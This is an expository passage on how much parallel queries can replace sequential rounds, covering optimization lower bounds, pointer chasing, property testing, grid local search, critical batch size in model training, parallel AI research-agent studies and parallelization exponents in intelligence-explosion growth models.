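Many cost functions have several valleys, and finding the lowest can be too hard even with unlimited rounds, so researchers often look for a *stationary point*, where the slope is at most $\varepsilon$. *The Adaptive Complexity of Finding a Stationary Point* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves that polynomially many parallel queries don't speed up this search either when the number of variables, $d$, is large. If the gradient changes smoothly, gradient descent takes order $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is optimal when $d$ is at least about $1/\varepsilon^4$. If the second derivatives also change smoothly, a version of Newton's method takes order $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ rounds, and no parallel method can improve on that order.

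Zhou and colleagues needed a new way to hide directions for their proof. They divide the variables at random into groups and make the function depend on differences between the totals of neighbouring groups. The experimenter learns only one group per round, as with the hidden layers in submodular maximization. An earlier argument used the part of each hidden direction that lies outside the span of the earlier queries, but a batch of d queries can span the entire space and leave no such part.

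With few variables, parallel queries help a great deal. In three dimensions with ε = 0.01, a one-round grid takes about a million queries, ignoring constants, while about 100 queries per round are enough with order log(1/ε) rounds. Zhou and colleagues give a method for any fixed number of rounds in between, and the extra power of 1/ε in its number of queries per round roughly halves with each added round. The experimenter surrounds her current point with walls of queries. If the function is too high on a wall for a path descending at a slope above ε to have reached it, a downhill path from her point must flatten out inside that wall, so she can discard everything outside it.

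Liu (2026), in *Randomized Parallel Complexity of Weakly Convex Optimization*, finds the same contrast for functions that can have both kinks and several valleys. A function is *weakly convex* if adding a fixed multiple of $\|x\|^2$ makes it convex, which limits how sharply it can curve downward. Finding a point close to one with slope at most ε takes order $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds in sufficiently high dimension, even with polynomially many queries per round. For ε = 0.01, that is about 100 million rounds. With a single variable and P queries per round, the number is only of order

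$$1+\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon^2)}{\log(P+1)},$$

when the function's other parameters are fixed. Without the constants, the second term is about 13 for one query per round and 2 for 99.

### Heavy-tailed noise and other distances

The saving from parallel gradients can be larger when the distance isn't Euclidean. Nie, Shyam and Bullins (2026), in *Bias-Reduced and Parallel Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Convex Optimization in $\ell_p$ Geometries*, measure distance by $(|x_1|^p+\dots+|x_d|^p)^{1/p}$ for a fixed p of at least 2. They also allow *heavy-tailed* noise, where rare errors in the gradient can be so large that their variance is infinite. The usual sequential method then takes order $1/\varepsilon^p$ steps. Their parallel method smooths the function with a distribution matched to p and takes order

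$$d^{\,p/(2p+2)}\,\varepsilon^{-p/(p+1)}$$

rounds, apart from logarithms. At p = 2 this is the familiar $d^{1/3}/\varepsilon^{2/3}$. At p = 4, with a million variables and ε = 0.01, it gives 10,000 rounds instead of 100 million. Part of that gain reflects how slow the sequential method is, since cutting planes would take about a million rounds if the gradients were exact.

Nie and colleagues also adapt Bubeck and colleagues' wall to these distances, which gives a lower bound of order $d^{p/(3p-2)}$ rounds, or $1/\varepsilon^p$ if that is smaller. The first expression is $\sqrt d$ at p = 2. In the example with p = 4, the adapted wall raises the lower bound to about 250 rounds, from about 5 by Diakonikolas and Guzmán's earlier argument. The new method needs about 40 times as many rounds as the new bound.

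## Problems in which removing one round multiplies the cost

In *pointer chasing*, each of n entries points to an entry, and the task is to start at a given one and follow k links. Each round reveals only one link, just as it reveals only one hidden direction in convex optimization or one nested layer in submodular maximization. An investigator faces this problem when she traces a faulty part from supplier to supplier among a million firms, and each firm's records list only its own supplier.

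With a million entries and ten links, ten rounds take ten queries. Nine rounds take a million, because in at least one round she has to follow two links, and she can't tell where the second one starts until she has read the first. To prove this, suppose an opponent fills in the entries only as she queries them:

1. In the first round, she queries the start and any other entries she likes. The opponent makes the start point to an entry outside this batch.
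2. In the second round, she can query that entry together with many others. The opponent makes it point to an entry that she hasn't queried in either round.
3. The opponent can continue like this as long as some entry remains unqueried, so each round reveals at most one link of the path.
4. After nine rounds, she knows at most nine links. She hasn't queried the entry where the next link begins, and it could point anywhere.

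The opponent fails only if she queries all million entries. Since she could do that in a single round, every plan with one to nine rounds needs the same number of queries. The search for a faulty version behaves very differently:

| Rounds | First faulty version among a million | End of a ten-link chain among a million entries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 10 |
| 9 | 33 | 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 297 | 1,000,000 |
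| 1 | 999,999 | 1,000,000 |

In the fault search, every test of a version inside the remaining range rules out some candidates, so the number of tests rises gradually as rounds are removed, scaling as $r\,n^{1/r}$ for $r$ rounds. In pointer chasing, reading an entry off the path gives no information about where the path goes.

### Accepting some risk of failure

The investigator can save a round with fewer queries if she accepts some risk of failure. In the first round, she queries the start and 115,000 random entries. The path has nine later stops before its end, and the chance that she sampled none of them is $0.885^9$, or about one in three. If she sampled at least one, she already knows the next link when she reaches it, and she finishes in nine rounds. Raising her chance of success to 99% takes about 400,000 queries.

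No method can do much better. Suppose each entry points to a randomly chosen entry and she makes q queries in all. Each time she reads a link, the chance that she has also queried its destination by the end of that round is at most q/n. She has nine opportunities to save a round this way, so she succeeds with probability at most about 9q/n. She therefore needs at least 74,000 queries for a two-in-three chance of success.

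Removing one round from a chain of k links among n entries takes on the order of n/k extra queries, so it matters less when the chain is long. With 1,000 links among a million entries, about 1,100 random queries give a two-in-three chance of saving a round. These roughly double the total number of queries. With ten links, the same chance of saving a round raises the total more than ten-thousandfold.

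### Two people with half the links each

The argument comes from *communication complexity*, which counts the bits that two people must exchange when each holds part of the data. Alice and Bob each have a list of n entries, and each entry points to an entry in the other's list. The path starts in Alice's list. If the lists have a million entries and they take turns naming the next entry, they can follow the path for ten steps with ten messages of 20 bits each.

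*Pointer Chasing with Unlimited Interaction* (Fischer, Oshman and colleagues, 2025) credits Papadimitriou and Sipser with introducing the problem. Papadimitriou and Sipser showed that with two links, a single message must be exponentially longer than the messages needed when two are allowed. Duris, Galil and Schnitger (1983), in *Lower Bounds on Communication Complexity*, proved a gap for every number of links k, but their bound of order $\sqrt n/(k^4\log^3 n)$ bits is less than one bit for k = 10 links and n = 1,000,000 entries.

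*Rounds in communication complexity revisited* (Nisan and Wigderson, 1993) strengthened this considerably by showing that, without randomness, k − 1 messages must contain order $n - k\log n$ bits in total. In the example, that is about a million bits, ignoring constants, compared with 200 for ten messages. The bound also holds for k messages if Bob has to speak first, because he doesn't yet know which of his entries matters.

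It is close to the best possible if Alice and Bob only want to know whether the final entry has an even number. Mao, Yang and Zhang (2024), in *Gadgetless Lifting Beats Round Elimination*, point out that Alice and Bob can start by sending one bit for each of their entries, showing whether it points to an even number. They can then skip the last link and send on the order of n bits in total.

Random sampling can also save a round here. In a protocol by Nisan and Wigderson, Alice and Bob share the contents of $10n/k$ random entries from each list and skip a round when the path reaches one of them. This takes order $(n/k+k)\log n$ bits. Mao and colleagues prove that order $n/k + k$ bits are necessary, even when the links are random and the answer may be wrong a third of the time.

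Fischer and colleagues show that limiting the number of rounds hardly matters for long chains. When k exceeds about $\sqrt n$, following the chain takes order $k\log(n/k)$ bits with unlimited rounds, and the sampling protocol uses close to that many with k − 1 rounds.

### A hierarchy for property testing

These bounds also apply to richer queries, such as asking for the sum of any chosen set of entries. Alice and Bob could answer each query by adding up their own parts and exchanging about 20 bits. If an experimenter could solve the problem with only a few such queries in too few rounds, Alice and Bob could follow her method and send fewer bits than the lower bound allows. Richer queries therefore can't make up for the missing round here, although they made one round enough in the search for a faulty version.

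Canonne and Gur (2017), in *An Adaptivity Hierarchy Theorem for Property Testing*, use this argument to study *property testing*. A tester has to accept an object that has some property and reject one that differs in at least a fraction ε of its positions from every object with the property, and it must be right with probability at least 2/3. Their theorem is:

- For every n and every whole number k from 0 to $n^{0.99}$, there is a property that a tester can check in k + 1 rounds with order k queries, up to logarithmic factors.
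- Any tester with only k rounds needs order n queries for the same property.

Their proof establishes a weaker result. Its central lemma gives a lower bound of order $n/(k^2\log n)$ queries, for k up to order $(n/\log n)^{1/3}$. Canonne and Gur later restated the theorem with k up to $n^{0.33}$ and a lower bound of order $n/k^2$, up to logarithmic factors.

A list has the property if its chain ends at an even number. Changing one entry can change where the chain ends, so nearly every list is close to one with the property, and a tester could accept every list. Canonne and Gur therefore encode the list with an error-correcting code. The codewords of any two different lists then differ in a constant fraction of positions, and a tester can still recover a single entry with a few queries. Each position of the codeword is a sum of entries, so the lower bound has to cover sums.

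They also prove a hierarchy for a more natural task, checking whether a network contains cycles of length 2k + 1 when each node has few links. For any fixed k, order 1/ε queries are enough with k + 1 rounds, but k rounds take at least order $\sqrt n$ queries for n nodes. For triangles (k = 1), an experimenter with two rounds can look up the neighbours of a few random nodes and then the neighbours of those. With one round, she has to choose all the nodes before she knows which are linked. Among a million nodes, she needs to choose on the order of 1,000 before two of them are likely to be neighbours.

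### Local search on a grid

Removing a round increases the number of queries much less when each link leads only to a nearby place. *The Query Complexity of Local Search and Brouwer in Rounds* (Brânzei and Li, 2021) studies a grid with d dimensions and n points along each side. A query returns the value at one point, and the experimenter wants a *local minimum*, a point whose value is no higher than any of its neighbours' values. Steepest descent repeatedly moves to the lowest neighbour, so each step depends on the one before. But the experimenter can query the whole boundary of a region at once, as with the walls of queries used to find a stationary point.

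For r rounds, their algorithm works as follows:

1. The experimenter divides the grid into equal cubes (squares in two dimensions) and queries every point on their boundaries.
2. She finds the lowest of these points and keeps the cube that contains it. Steepest descent from this point can't leave the cube, because it would have to pass through a boundary point with a still lower value. The cube therefore contains a local minimum.
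3. She divides this cube into smaller ones and repeats the process. In the last round, she queries every point in the remaining cube.

On a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 points, two rounds with squares of side 100 take 39,600 queries for the boundaries and 9,604 for the inside of one square, about 49,000 in total. Three rounds, with squares of side 250 and then 50, take about 22,000.

Smaller cubes make the current round more expensive and the next one cheaper. Balancing the rounds gives a total of order

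$$n^{(d-1)\,d^r/(d^r-1)}.$$

In two dimensions, the exponents are 2, 4/3, 8/7 and 16/15 for one to four rounds, the same as for finding a maximum by comparisons. Brânzei and Li show that in one dimension the number of queries is of order $n^{1/r}$, as in the search for a faulty version. The table applies these formulas to grids of a million points, leaving out constants.

| Rounds | Line of 1,000,000 | Square of side 1,000 | Cube of side 100 |
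|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 32,000 |
| 3 | 100 | 2,700 | 14,000 |
| Order log n | 20 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

In higher dimensions, boundaries contain a larger share of the points, so the experimenter needs more queries however they divide the space. The same formula, with 1/ε in place of n, gives the number of queries needed to find an approximate *Brouwer fixed point*, a point that a continuous map from a cube to itself moves by at most ε.

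#### The hidden staircase

Brânzei and Li prove that for any fixed number of rounds, no algorithm can improve on this order, even with randomness. In their proof, they hide a path that starts at a corner of the grid. The value falls by one with each step along the path and equals the distance from the corner everywhere else, so queries off the path don't show where the path goes. The path consists of r long pieces, and the experimenter learns roughly one piece per round. Each piece lies in a smaller cube than the one before, which keeps the number of queries below that of pointer chasing.

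#### Many more rounds

In three or more dimensions, randomness helps once there are many rounds. The experimenter first queries a random sample of points and then descends from the one with the lowest value. A cube of side 100 has a million points, and the lowest of 1,000 random points is probably among the few thousand lowest overall, in which case the descent can't take more than a few thousand steps.

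Brânzei and Li shorten the descent by overlapping its stages. While a slow search runs from one point, the experimenter queries the boundary of a cube around that point and immediately starts another search from the lowest boundary point. If the first search later finds a point lower than every point on the boundary, the cube must contain a local minimum, and she looks for it there. If each search takes r rounds, t overlapping searches take about t + r rounds instead of tr. For the cube of side 100, their formula gives about 4,600 queries in 10 rounds, 2,200 in 100 rounds and 1,000 in 1,000 rounds.

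### A few possible next steps

The investigator can also shorten a chain if each link has only a few possible destinations. Suppose a public register lists b possible suppliers for every firm. To follow j links in one round, she queries the current firm, its b possible suppliers, their b² possible suppliers, and so on. This takes

$$1+b+b^2+\dots+b^{j-1}=\frac{b^j-1}{b-1}$$

queries, which grows as $b^j$. Only j of them turn out to be on the path.

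Canonne and Gur describe the same method for testers. A one-round tester that makes about $b^q$ queries can replace an adaptive tester that makes $q$ queries, each with $b$ possible answers. For yes/no answers, the one-round tester makes $2^q-1$ queries.

For a chain of ten links among a million firms, the totals are:

| Rounds | 2 possible suppliers | 10 possible suppliers | Any firm possible |
|---|---|---|---|
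| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 11 | 19 | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 15 | 55 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 62 | 22,222 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Removing one of the ten rounds adds only b − 1 queries, so there is no sudden jump when b is small. Removing many rounds still requires many more queries. With w queries per round, she can follow about $\log_b\bigl((b-1)w+1\bigr)$ links in each round. With two possible suppliers (b = 2), this is $\log_2(w+1)$, so doubling the queries per round adds only about one link per round. The speed-up is the same as in the search for a faulty version, where each test also has two possible results.

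### Predictable links

Structure in the problem can make several links predictable at once. Fischer and colleagues note that if all the links are random, the path starts to repeat itself after about $\sqrt n$ steps, or around 1,000 for a million entries. After that, the path follows only links that the investigator has already read.

Brânzei and Li find that a hidden path on a grid isn't hard to follow if it is too regular or too irregular. If the path consists of straight segments, a fully adaptive experimenter can find the end of each by binary search instead of following it point by point. If it turns at random after every step, she can't predict its direction, but it stays near its starting point for a long time, which a batch of queries around that point can exploit.

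Symmetry can remove the need for sequential queries. Canonne and Gur cite a result for dense graphs, where each query checks whether two nodes are linked. If an adaptive tester can check a property with q queries, a one-round tester can do so with order q² queries. The names of the nodes don't matter, so the tester can pick a random set of nodes and query every pair in it.

A cheap simulator can also replace most of the rounds, even if it makes mistakes. Suppose it predicts each of the ten links correctly with probability a. The investigator runs it through the whole chain and then queries all ten predicted entries in one real round. The answers confirm the path up to the first wrong prediction and give the correct link there, so she can restart the simulator from the right place. Each wrong prediction among the first nine links adds one round, and the averages are

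$$1+9(1-a)\ \text{rounds}\qquad\text{and}\qquad 10+45(1-a)\ \text{queries}.$$

She needs an average of 1.9 rounds and 14.5 queries with 90% accuracy, and 5.5 rounds and 32.5 queries with 50% accuracy. The simulator still has to work through the links one after another, so this saves time only if a simulated step is much faster than a real query.

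## Batch size in model training and parallel AI research agents

Training a neural network takes thousands of rounds, called *steps*. In each step, a computer estimates the gradient of the model's error from a batch of examples and adjusts the model's parameters slightly. Each step must start from the model adjusted in the previous one, so extra machines can process more examples per step but can't run later steps early. All the examples in a batch measure the gradient at the same point, so a larger batch helps only by averaging out noise.

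### The critical batch size

Suppose the model has a single setting, the true gradient is g, and the gradient from one example varies around g with variance v. Averaging B examples reduces the variance to v/B. If the error curves upward at a rate h, moving against the estimated gradient by a times its size lowers the error on average by

$$a g^2-\frac{h a^2}{2}\left(g^2+\frac{v}{B}\right).$$

With the best choice of a, this equals

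$$\frac{g^2}{2h}\cdot\frac{1}{1+B_c/B},\qquad B_c=\frac{v}{g^2}.$$

The first factor is the progress that an exact gradient would allow, and the second is the share of that progress that a batch of B examples achieves. $B_c$ is the *critical batch size*. If g is 1 and the examples have a standard deviation of 30, $B_c$ is 900. A batch of 90 then makes 9% of the possible progress, a batch of 900 makes 50%, and a batch of 9,000 makes 91%. The first tenfold increase in batch size multiplies the progress per step by 5.5, and the second multiplies it by only about 1.8.

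Sam McCandlish and colleagues worked this out for models with many settings in 2018. Let $S_{\min}$ be the number of steps that training would take with exact gradients. With batches of B, it takes $S = S_{\min}(1+B_c/B)$ steps, which use $E = BS = E_{\min}(1+B/B_c)$ examples, where $E_{\min} = B_c S_{\min}$. Multiplying the two excesses gives

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}}-1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}}-1\right)=1.$$

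| Batch size | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| $B_c/10$ | 11 | 1.1 |
| $B_c$ | 2 | 2 |
| $3B_c$ | 1.33 | 4 |
| $10B_c$ | 1.1 | 11 |

At the critical batch size, training takes twice the minimum number of steps ($S_{\min}$) and twice the minimum number of examples. No batch size can bring training below $S_{\min}$ steps, whereas the engineer looking for a faulty version could finish in one round if she ran enough tests.

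The relation treats $B_c$ as constant. In practice, the gradient usually shrinks as the model improves, so $v/g^2$ rises and later steps can benefit from larger batches.

### Measurements on language models

Language models process text in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) sets its batch sizes with a formula that Zhang and others fitted to measurements in 2024. The formula gives a critical batch size of about $22.91\,D^{0.47}$ tokens for a training run on $D$ tokens.

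For a billion tokens, the formula gives batches of about 390,000 tokens and 2,600 steps. For 152 billion, it gives 4.1 million tokens and 37,000 steps. Training on 152 times as much text therefore allows batches 11 times as large but still takes 14 times as many steps.

When the amount of training text is fixed, too large a batch produces a worse final model. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens in runs of 10.4 billion tokens. The lowest error, measured as training loss, differed by at most 0.001 for batches up to 1 million tokens and by at most 0.004 at 2 million. The number of steps fell from about 40,000 with the smallest batch to about 5,000 with the largest, removing seven-eighths of the rounds with almost no change in loss.

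That result required retuning the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. The best rate rose roughly as the 0.56 power of the batch size, or about 3.2 times for batches eight times larger. The paper concludes that all its batches were below the critical size, although the 2024 formula would put that size at about 1.2 million tokens. An estimate from one training set-up is therefore only a rough guide to another.

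### The shortest possible training run

The shortest possible training time is the minimum number of steps multiplied by the shortest possible time per step. Even with unlimited machines, each step takes some time because the model's layers run in sequence, first forward and then backward. If several machines share a layer, they have to exchange partial results before the next layer can start.

Suppose a model has 100 layers, each pass through a layer requires two exchanges, and each exchange takes at least 10 microseconds. A step passes through every layer twice, so the exchanges alone take at least 4 milliseconds. The 37,000-step run above would then take at least two and a half minutes, even if the arithmetic took no time. A real run takes much longer, because the number of chips is limited and moving large amounts of data between them takes time.

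This minimum rises as training runs grow. Under the 2024 formula, training on 100 times as much text takes about 11 times as many steps at the critical batch size. A model with more layers also needs more time per step.

### Broad and narrow search with the same number of experiments

An AI research agent is a language model that changes a program, runs it, reads the result and decides what to try next. For such an agent, a whole training run is a single query. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), experiments took 67% to 83% of the agents' elapsed time. Even if parallel machines made the experiments instant, these agents would finish only three to six times faster.

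*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) compared six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. Each agent ran each task three times, with 100 experiments per run, for a total of 324 runs. All the agents used the same language model and the same tools for editing and running code. The study fixed the number of experiments but did not limit the computing agents used for reasoning between experiments.

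The simplest agent, Andrej Karpathy's Autoresearch, makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the result improves. It scored 0.192, where 1 is the full range of the task's measure. The best agent, The AI Scientist v2, scored 0.193 with a tree search that can return to any earlier version. Of the six agents, the one closest to a non-adaptive plan generates a batch of ideas at the start and develops each one separately. It ranked in the bottom two, though the agents also differed in other ways.

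Greedy search tended to do better on tasks where many small changes help, and broader search on tasks where improvements are rare. Zou and colleagues then built an agent that starts greedily and branches out when it stops improving, and it beat all six. The variety of an agent's solutions was not significantly associated with its final score. Each agent ran the same number of experiments, with no sharing between runs, so the results don't measure how much time parallel branches would save.

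Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, also matched the number of experiments, but compared Autoresearch, a single agent, with a team of nine. Three of the nine agents propose experiments and six run them. The team shares all its results, including a list of failed directions, and criticizes proposals before running them. On a task of improving a small language model's training, the team needed 34 experiments to reach a given error, and Autoresearch needed 65. Starting from a model it had already improved, the team found seven more improvements in 93 experiments, while Autoresearch found none in 100.

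The team used more tokens, so part of its advantage may come from more thinking per experiment. Gao and colleagues tested the value of sharing by running a version in which the agents couldn't see one another's results. The effect varied widely between tasks. The score fell from 0.924 to 0.435 on a problem about communication between cells, but only from 0.867 to 0.853 on predicting a drug side effect.

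### More workers on one problem

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) directly varied the number of workers. They tested the system on 30 past data-science competitions and scored it by the approximate percentage of competitors' entries it beat. Each worker has its own graphics processor (GPU) and doesn't have to wait for the others. When a worker finishes, a central program gives it one or two earlier solutions to improve or combine, favouring those with high scores.

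| Workers | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| 4 | 56.9 | 71.2 | 76.5 |
| 8 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| 8, starting every attempt from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

The standard errors are about 3.5 to 4 points. Four workers did far better than one at every time limit, but going from four to eight made no clear difference after the first few hours.

The last row shows the value of adaptivity. Its eight workers didn't see one another's solutions or build on their own earlier ones. They led the single worker at first, but after 72 hours they were less than two points ahead, despite using eight times as much computing. Because they couldn't learn from other workers or from their own attempts, the comparison can't show how much each kind of learning contributes.

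Eight workers outperformed one with the same total computing. They scored 59.9 after three hours, while the single worker scored 56.8 after 24 hours, and the gap grew to 7.5 points at 144 GPU-hours. In principle, one worker can run the same experiments as eight, one after another, so the best sequential plan can't be worse than a parallel one with the same computing. The single worker was therefore following a poor sequential plan. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suggest that it got stuck near early solutions, while the eight workers built up a more varied collection. Batches had a similar advantage in the electrode experiments described under Bayesian optimization.

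They also fitted a formula for the score after t hours with N workers:

$$P=100\,\frac{g}{g+1},\qquad g=0.973\,\log(2.631\,t+1)\,\log(4.854\,N+1).$$

With logarithms to base 10, the formula gives scores of 63 for one worker and 78 for eight after 72 hours, close to the measured scores. But the equation is written so that enough workers can reach a perfect score in any amount of time. According to the formula, about 670,000 workers could match in one hour what eight achieve in 72, although training a single model for some of these competitions takes hours. The data cover only one to eight workers, so they can't test this prediction.

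### A hundred agents for twelve hours

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, let as many as 100 agents work on the same problem for 12 hours each. They used 12 tasks, including writing fast GPU code and formal proofs, and counted only the best solution any agent found.

When the agents worked independently, the first 20 achieved 60% to 94% of the improvement that 100 achieved. A simple model explains why the gains shrink. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the best of N independent agents scores on average

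$$\mu+\sigma a_N,\qquad a_N\approx\sqrt{2\ln N}\ \text{for large } N.$$

The exact value of $a_N$ is 1.54 for 10 agents, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so each of these tenfold increases adds less than one standard deviation to the expected best score. On a task that involved classifying the nodes of a network, a single agent averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. The model predicts a score of about 70 for the best of ten agents, and the measured score was 69.1.

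Letting agents share results raised the scores further. Ten agents that could read and write notes on a common forum scored 79.0 on average on the same task. The best of ten such teams (100 agents in total) beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of 12 tasks and scored 27% higher on average across all 12. The largest gain, from 19.0 to 54.8, came on a proof task where single agents rarely succeeded.

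Sharing among too many agents lowered scores. On the four tasks where Wang and colleagues tried one large team, the team scored lower with 100 agents than with 64, and ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. The agents in a team often copied one another. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a new best solution within ten minutes after it appeared. Copying spreads progress quickly but also pulls the whole team toward one approach. These large-team results come from only one to five runs per size. Better ways of sharing might also support larger teams, since the forum's index showed agents in the largest teams only new or unread posts.

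All these arrangements used the same number of agent-hours. To compare parallel with sequential effort, Wang and colleagues also varied the session length on the network task. Doubling an agent's time from six to twelve hours raised its average score by 0.7 points, from 52.0 to 52.7. Adding a second agent for the first six hours instead raised it by 5.4 points. The agents made little use of extra rounds, but one task with one model can't show whether stronger agents would do the same.

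Researchers could run the same test on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed accuracy as quickly as possible. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) made 6,840 agent runs on this problem, averaging about ten hours each, but it varied the models, hints and search procedures, not the number of agents. *Aster* (2026) reports that its system reduced the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations.

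### Time saved with more robots and GPUs

Physical experiments add the cost of equipment. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had each agent develop a control program for a task using its own two-armed robot. Each agent tested its own ideas, and agents copied or merged one another's successful code through a shared repository.

| Task | Time with 1 robot | Time with 8 robots | Robot-hours, 1 robot | Robot-hours, 8 robots |
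|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a T-shaped block into place | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | 5 | 16 |
| Inserting pins into holes | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | over 1.5 | 5.3 |

Eight robots finished the first task about 2.5 times as fast and the second at least 2.25 times as fast, while using roughly three times as much robot time. Even the search for a faulty version, which gains little from parallel tests, would finish about 3.2 times as fast with eight machines.

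Part of the shortfall came from idle robots. In the pin task, GPU use rose as the fleet grew, but each robot spent a smaller share of its time on experiments because the agents spent more time summarizing one another's work. The agents' token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the fleet up to four robots, but jumped at eight. The total number of tokens needed to reach a working program grew much faster than the time needed fell.

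In the language-model task that Gao and colleagues studied, using two GPUs reduced the time per experiment by a factor of 1.52, and four reduced it by a factor of 2.18. They explain that adding GPUs doesn't shorten the agents' reasoning. These figures imply that only about 70% of the original time shrinks with more GPUs. If that share stayed the same, even unlimited GPUs would make the team only a little over three times faster.

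### Several look-ups per turn

Researchers can measure the loss from using fewer rounds more cleanly with agents that search the web, because they can set the exact number of queries in each round. In *W&D*, Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026) told an agent based on GPT-5 how many searches or other tool calls to make in each turn and limited the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of 100 difficult research questions that the agent answered correctly.

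| Most turns allowed | 1 call per turn | 3 calls per turn | 8 calls per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44 | 48 | 56 |
| 25 | 55 | 68 | 67 |
| 50 | 60 | 66 | 65 |
| 100 | 66 | 68 | 63 |

With three calls per turn and a limit of 25 turns, the agent used 16 turns on average, or about 48 calls, and answered 68% correctly. With one call per turn, it took about 46 turns to reach 66%. Making three calls at once thus reduced the number of turns by about two-thirds with roughly the same number of calls. Eight calls per turn were less efficient, since the agent made about 80 calls in ten turns and reached 56%, while it reached 60% with about 32 single calls. Each percentage has a standard error of about five points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

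Fewer turns also saved time and money. Lin and colleagues compared a run that made one call per turn and reached 66% accuracy with a run that made three and reached 68%. With three calls, the average time per question fell from 1,523 to 904 seconds, and the cost of 100 questions fell from $102.50 to $65.70, partly because the model reasoned less often.

Some of the extra calls were near-duplicates, but even these were sometimes useful. In one case, a tool failed to read a document and returned a made-up answer. The agent that made several calls got inconsistent answers and so searched again, while the agent that made only one call accepted the false answer.

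The order of wide and narrow rounds also mattered. Starting with three calls per turn and narrowing to one did better than making three throughout, and starting with one and widening did worst. The best bandit plans instead use larger batches later, but they have to limit losses along the way, while a web search is judged only by its final answer.

### Idle machines and repeated work

Agents often fail to use the parallel machines they have. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Automating ML for Science*, gave each agent eight GPUs for 12 hours to improve published scientific models. The agents left much of this capacity unused and soon settled into small variations on one approach. Codex typically started a long program early and then waited for it to finish. Adding short written guides on finding ideas, managing experiments and checking progress raised the average improvement from 10.4%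 to 20.1% for Claude Opus, and from 4.4% to 8.1% for Codex, with the same GPUs and time limit. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, moving Codex from one GPU to eight faster ones with a matched budget lowered its average score by 0.24.

The largest campaign, described in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026), gives the clearest figures on repeated proposals. Two agents worked for 27 days on detecting collisions in dashboard-camera videos, using up to 16 GPUs and a shared table of results. The system generated 42,042 candidate experiments, including automatic variations on the agents' ideas, and ran 10,469 of them. It dropped the rest as near-duplicates or low priorities, so duplicates made up at most about three-quarters of the candidates. The GPUs were busy only about 31% of the time. The campaign didn't include a sequential run with the same number of experiments,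 so it doesn't show how much the agents gained or lost by working in parallel.

More than 7,000 of the experiments ran before the last of four software bugs was fixed, and the best score jumped with the fixes. Progress was slow after the last fix. Li fitted a curve in which the remaining gap to the best achievable score is proportional to the number of experiments raised to the power −0.11, so halving the gap would take more than 500 times as many experiments.

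## Parallel research effort in models of an intelligence explosion

An *intelligence explosion* is AI progress that keeps accelerating because AI does the research. In the *software* version, the number of computer chips stays fixed and all the progress comes from better algorithms and training methods. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, argues that this feedback loop could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

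In an intelligence explosion, much of the extra research effort would come from running many AI researchers at once. The agent experiments described above used at most a hundred agents on one problem, while an automated laboratory might run hundreds of thousands. Forecasters therefore rely on models of economic growth, which reduce the effects of parallel work to one or two numbers.

### The parallelization exponent

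The usual model counts N times as many researchers as $N^\lambda$ times as much progress per year, where λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, doubling the workforce doubles the speed of progress. With a smaller λ, some of the extra researchers repeat one another's work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, writes the model as

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=\delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta},$$

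where A is the level of AI technology, R is research effort and δ is a constant. The number β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

The table shows how much progress speeds up for several values of λ. The last column gives the speed-up when the same number of machines search for a faulty version.

| Researchers, as a multiple | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.1 | Search for a faulty version |
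|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 16 | 2.0 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 16,000 | 250 | 4.0 | 20 |

With 50 times the workers, λ = 0.4 gives nearly the same speed-up as the search. With a million times the workers, it gives over ten times the search's speed-up. An experiment with a few dozen agents therefore can't show which curve a much larger workforce would follow.

An experimenter can measure λ by comparing how long teams of different sizes take to reach the same result, since that time is proportional to $1/R^\lambda$ in the model. Comparing results after a fixed time would mix the effects of λ and β, because the larger team gets further and faces harder ideas. By this measure, the eight robots that finished a task 2.5 times as fast as a single robot had an exponent of 0.44, and the web-search agent that made three calls per turn had an exponent of about 0.96.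 On the data-science competitions, eight workers needed less than an eighth of a single worker's time, so their exponent was above 1, probably because the single worker searched badly.

### When the feedback loop accelerates

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and research effort grows as $A^\eta$ because better algorithms let the same chips do more work. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

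$$A^{\lambda\eta-\beta}.$$

With η = 1 and β = 0.5, if the exponent λ is 0.7, the growth rate rises by 15% each time technology doubles, so progress accelerates. If λ is 0.4, the growth rate falls by 7% per doubling, so progress slows and the explosion is not sustained.

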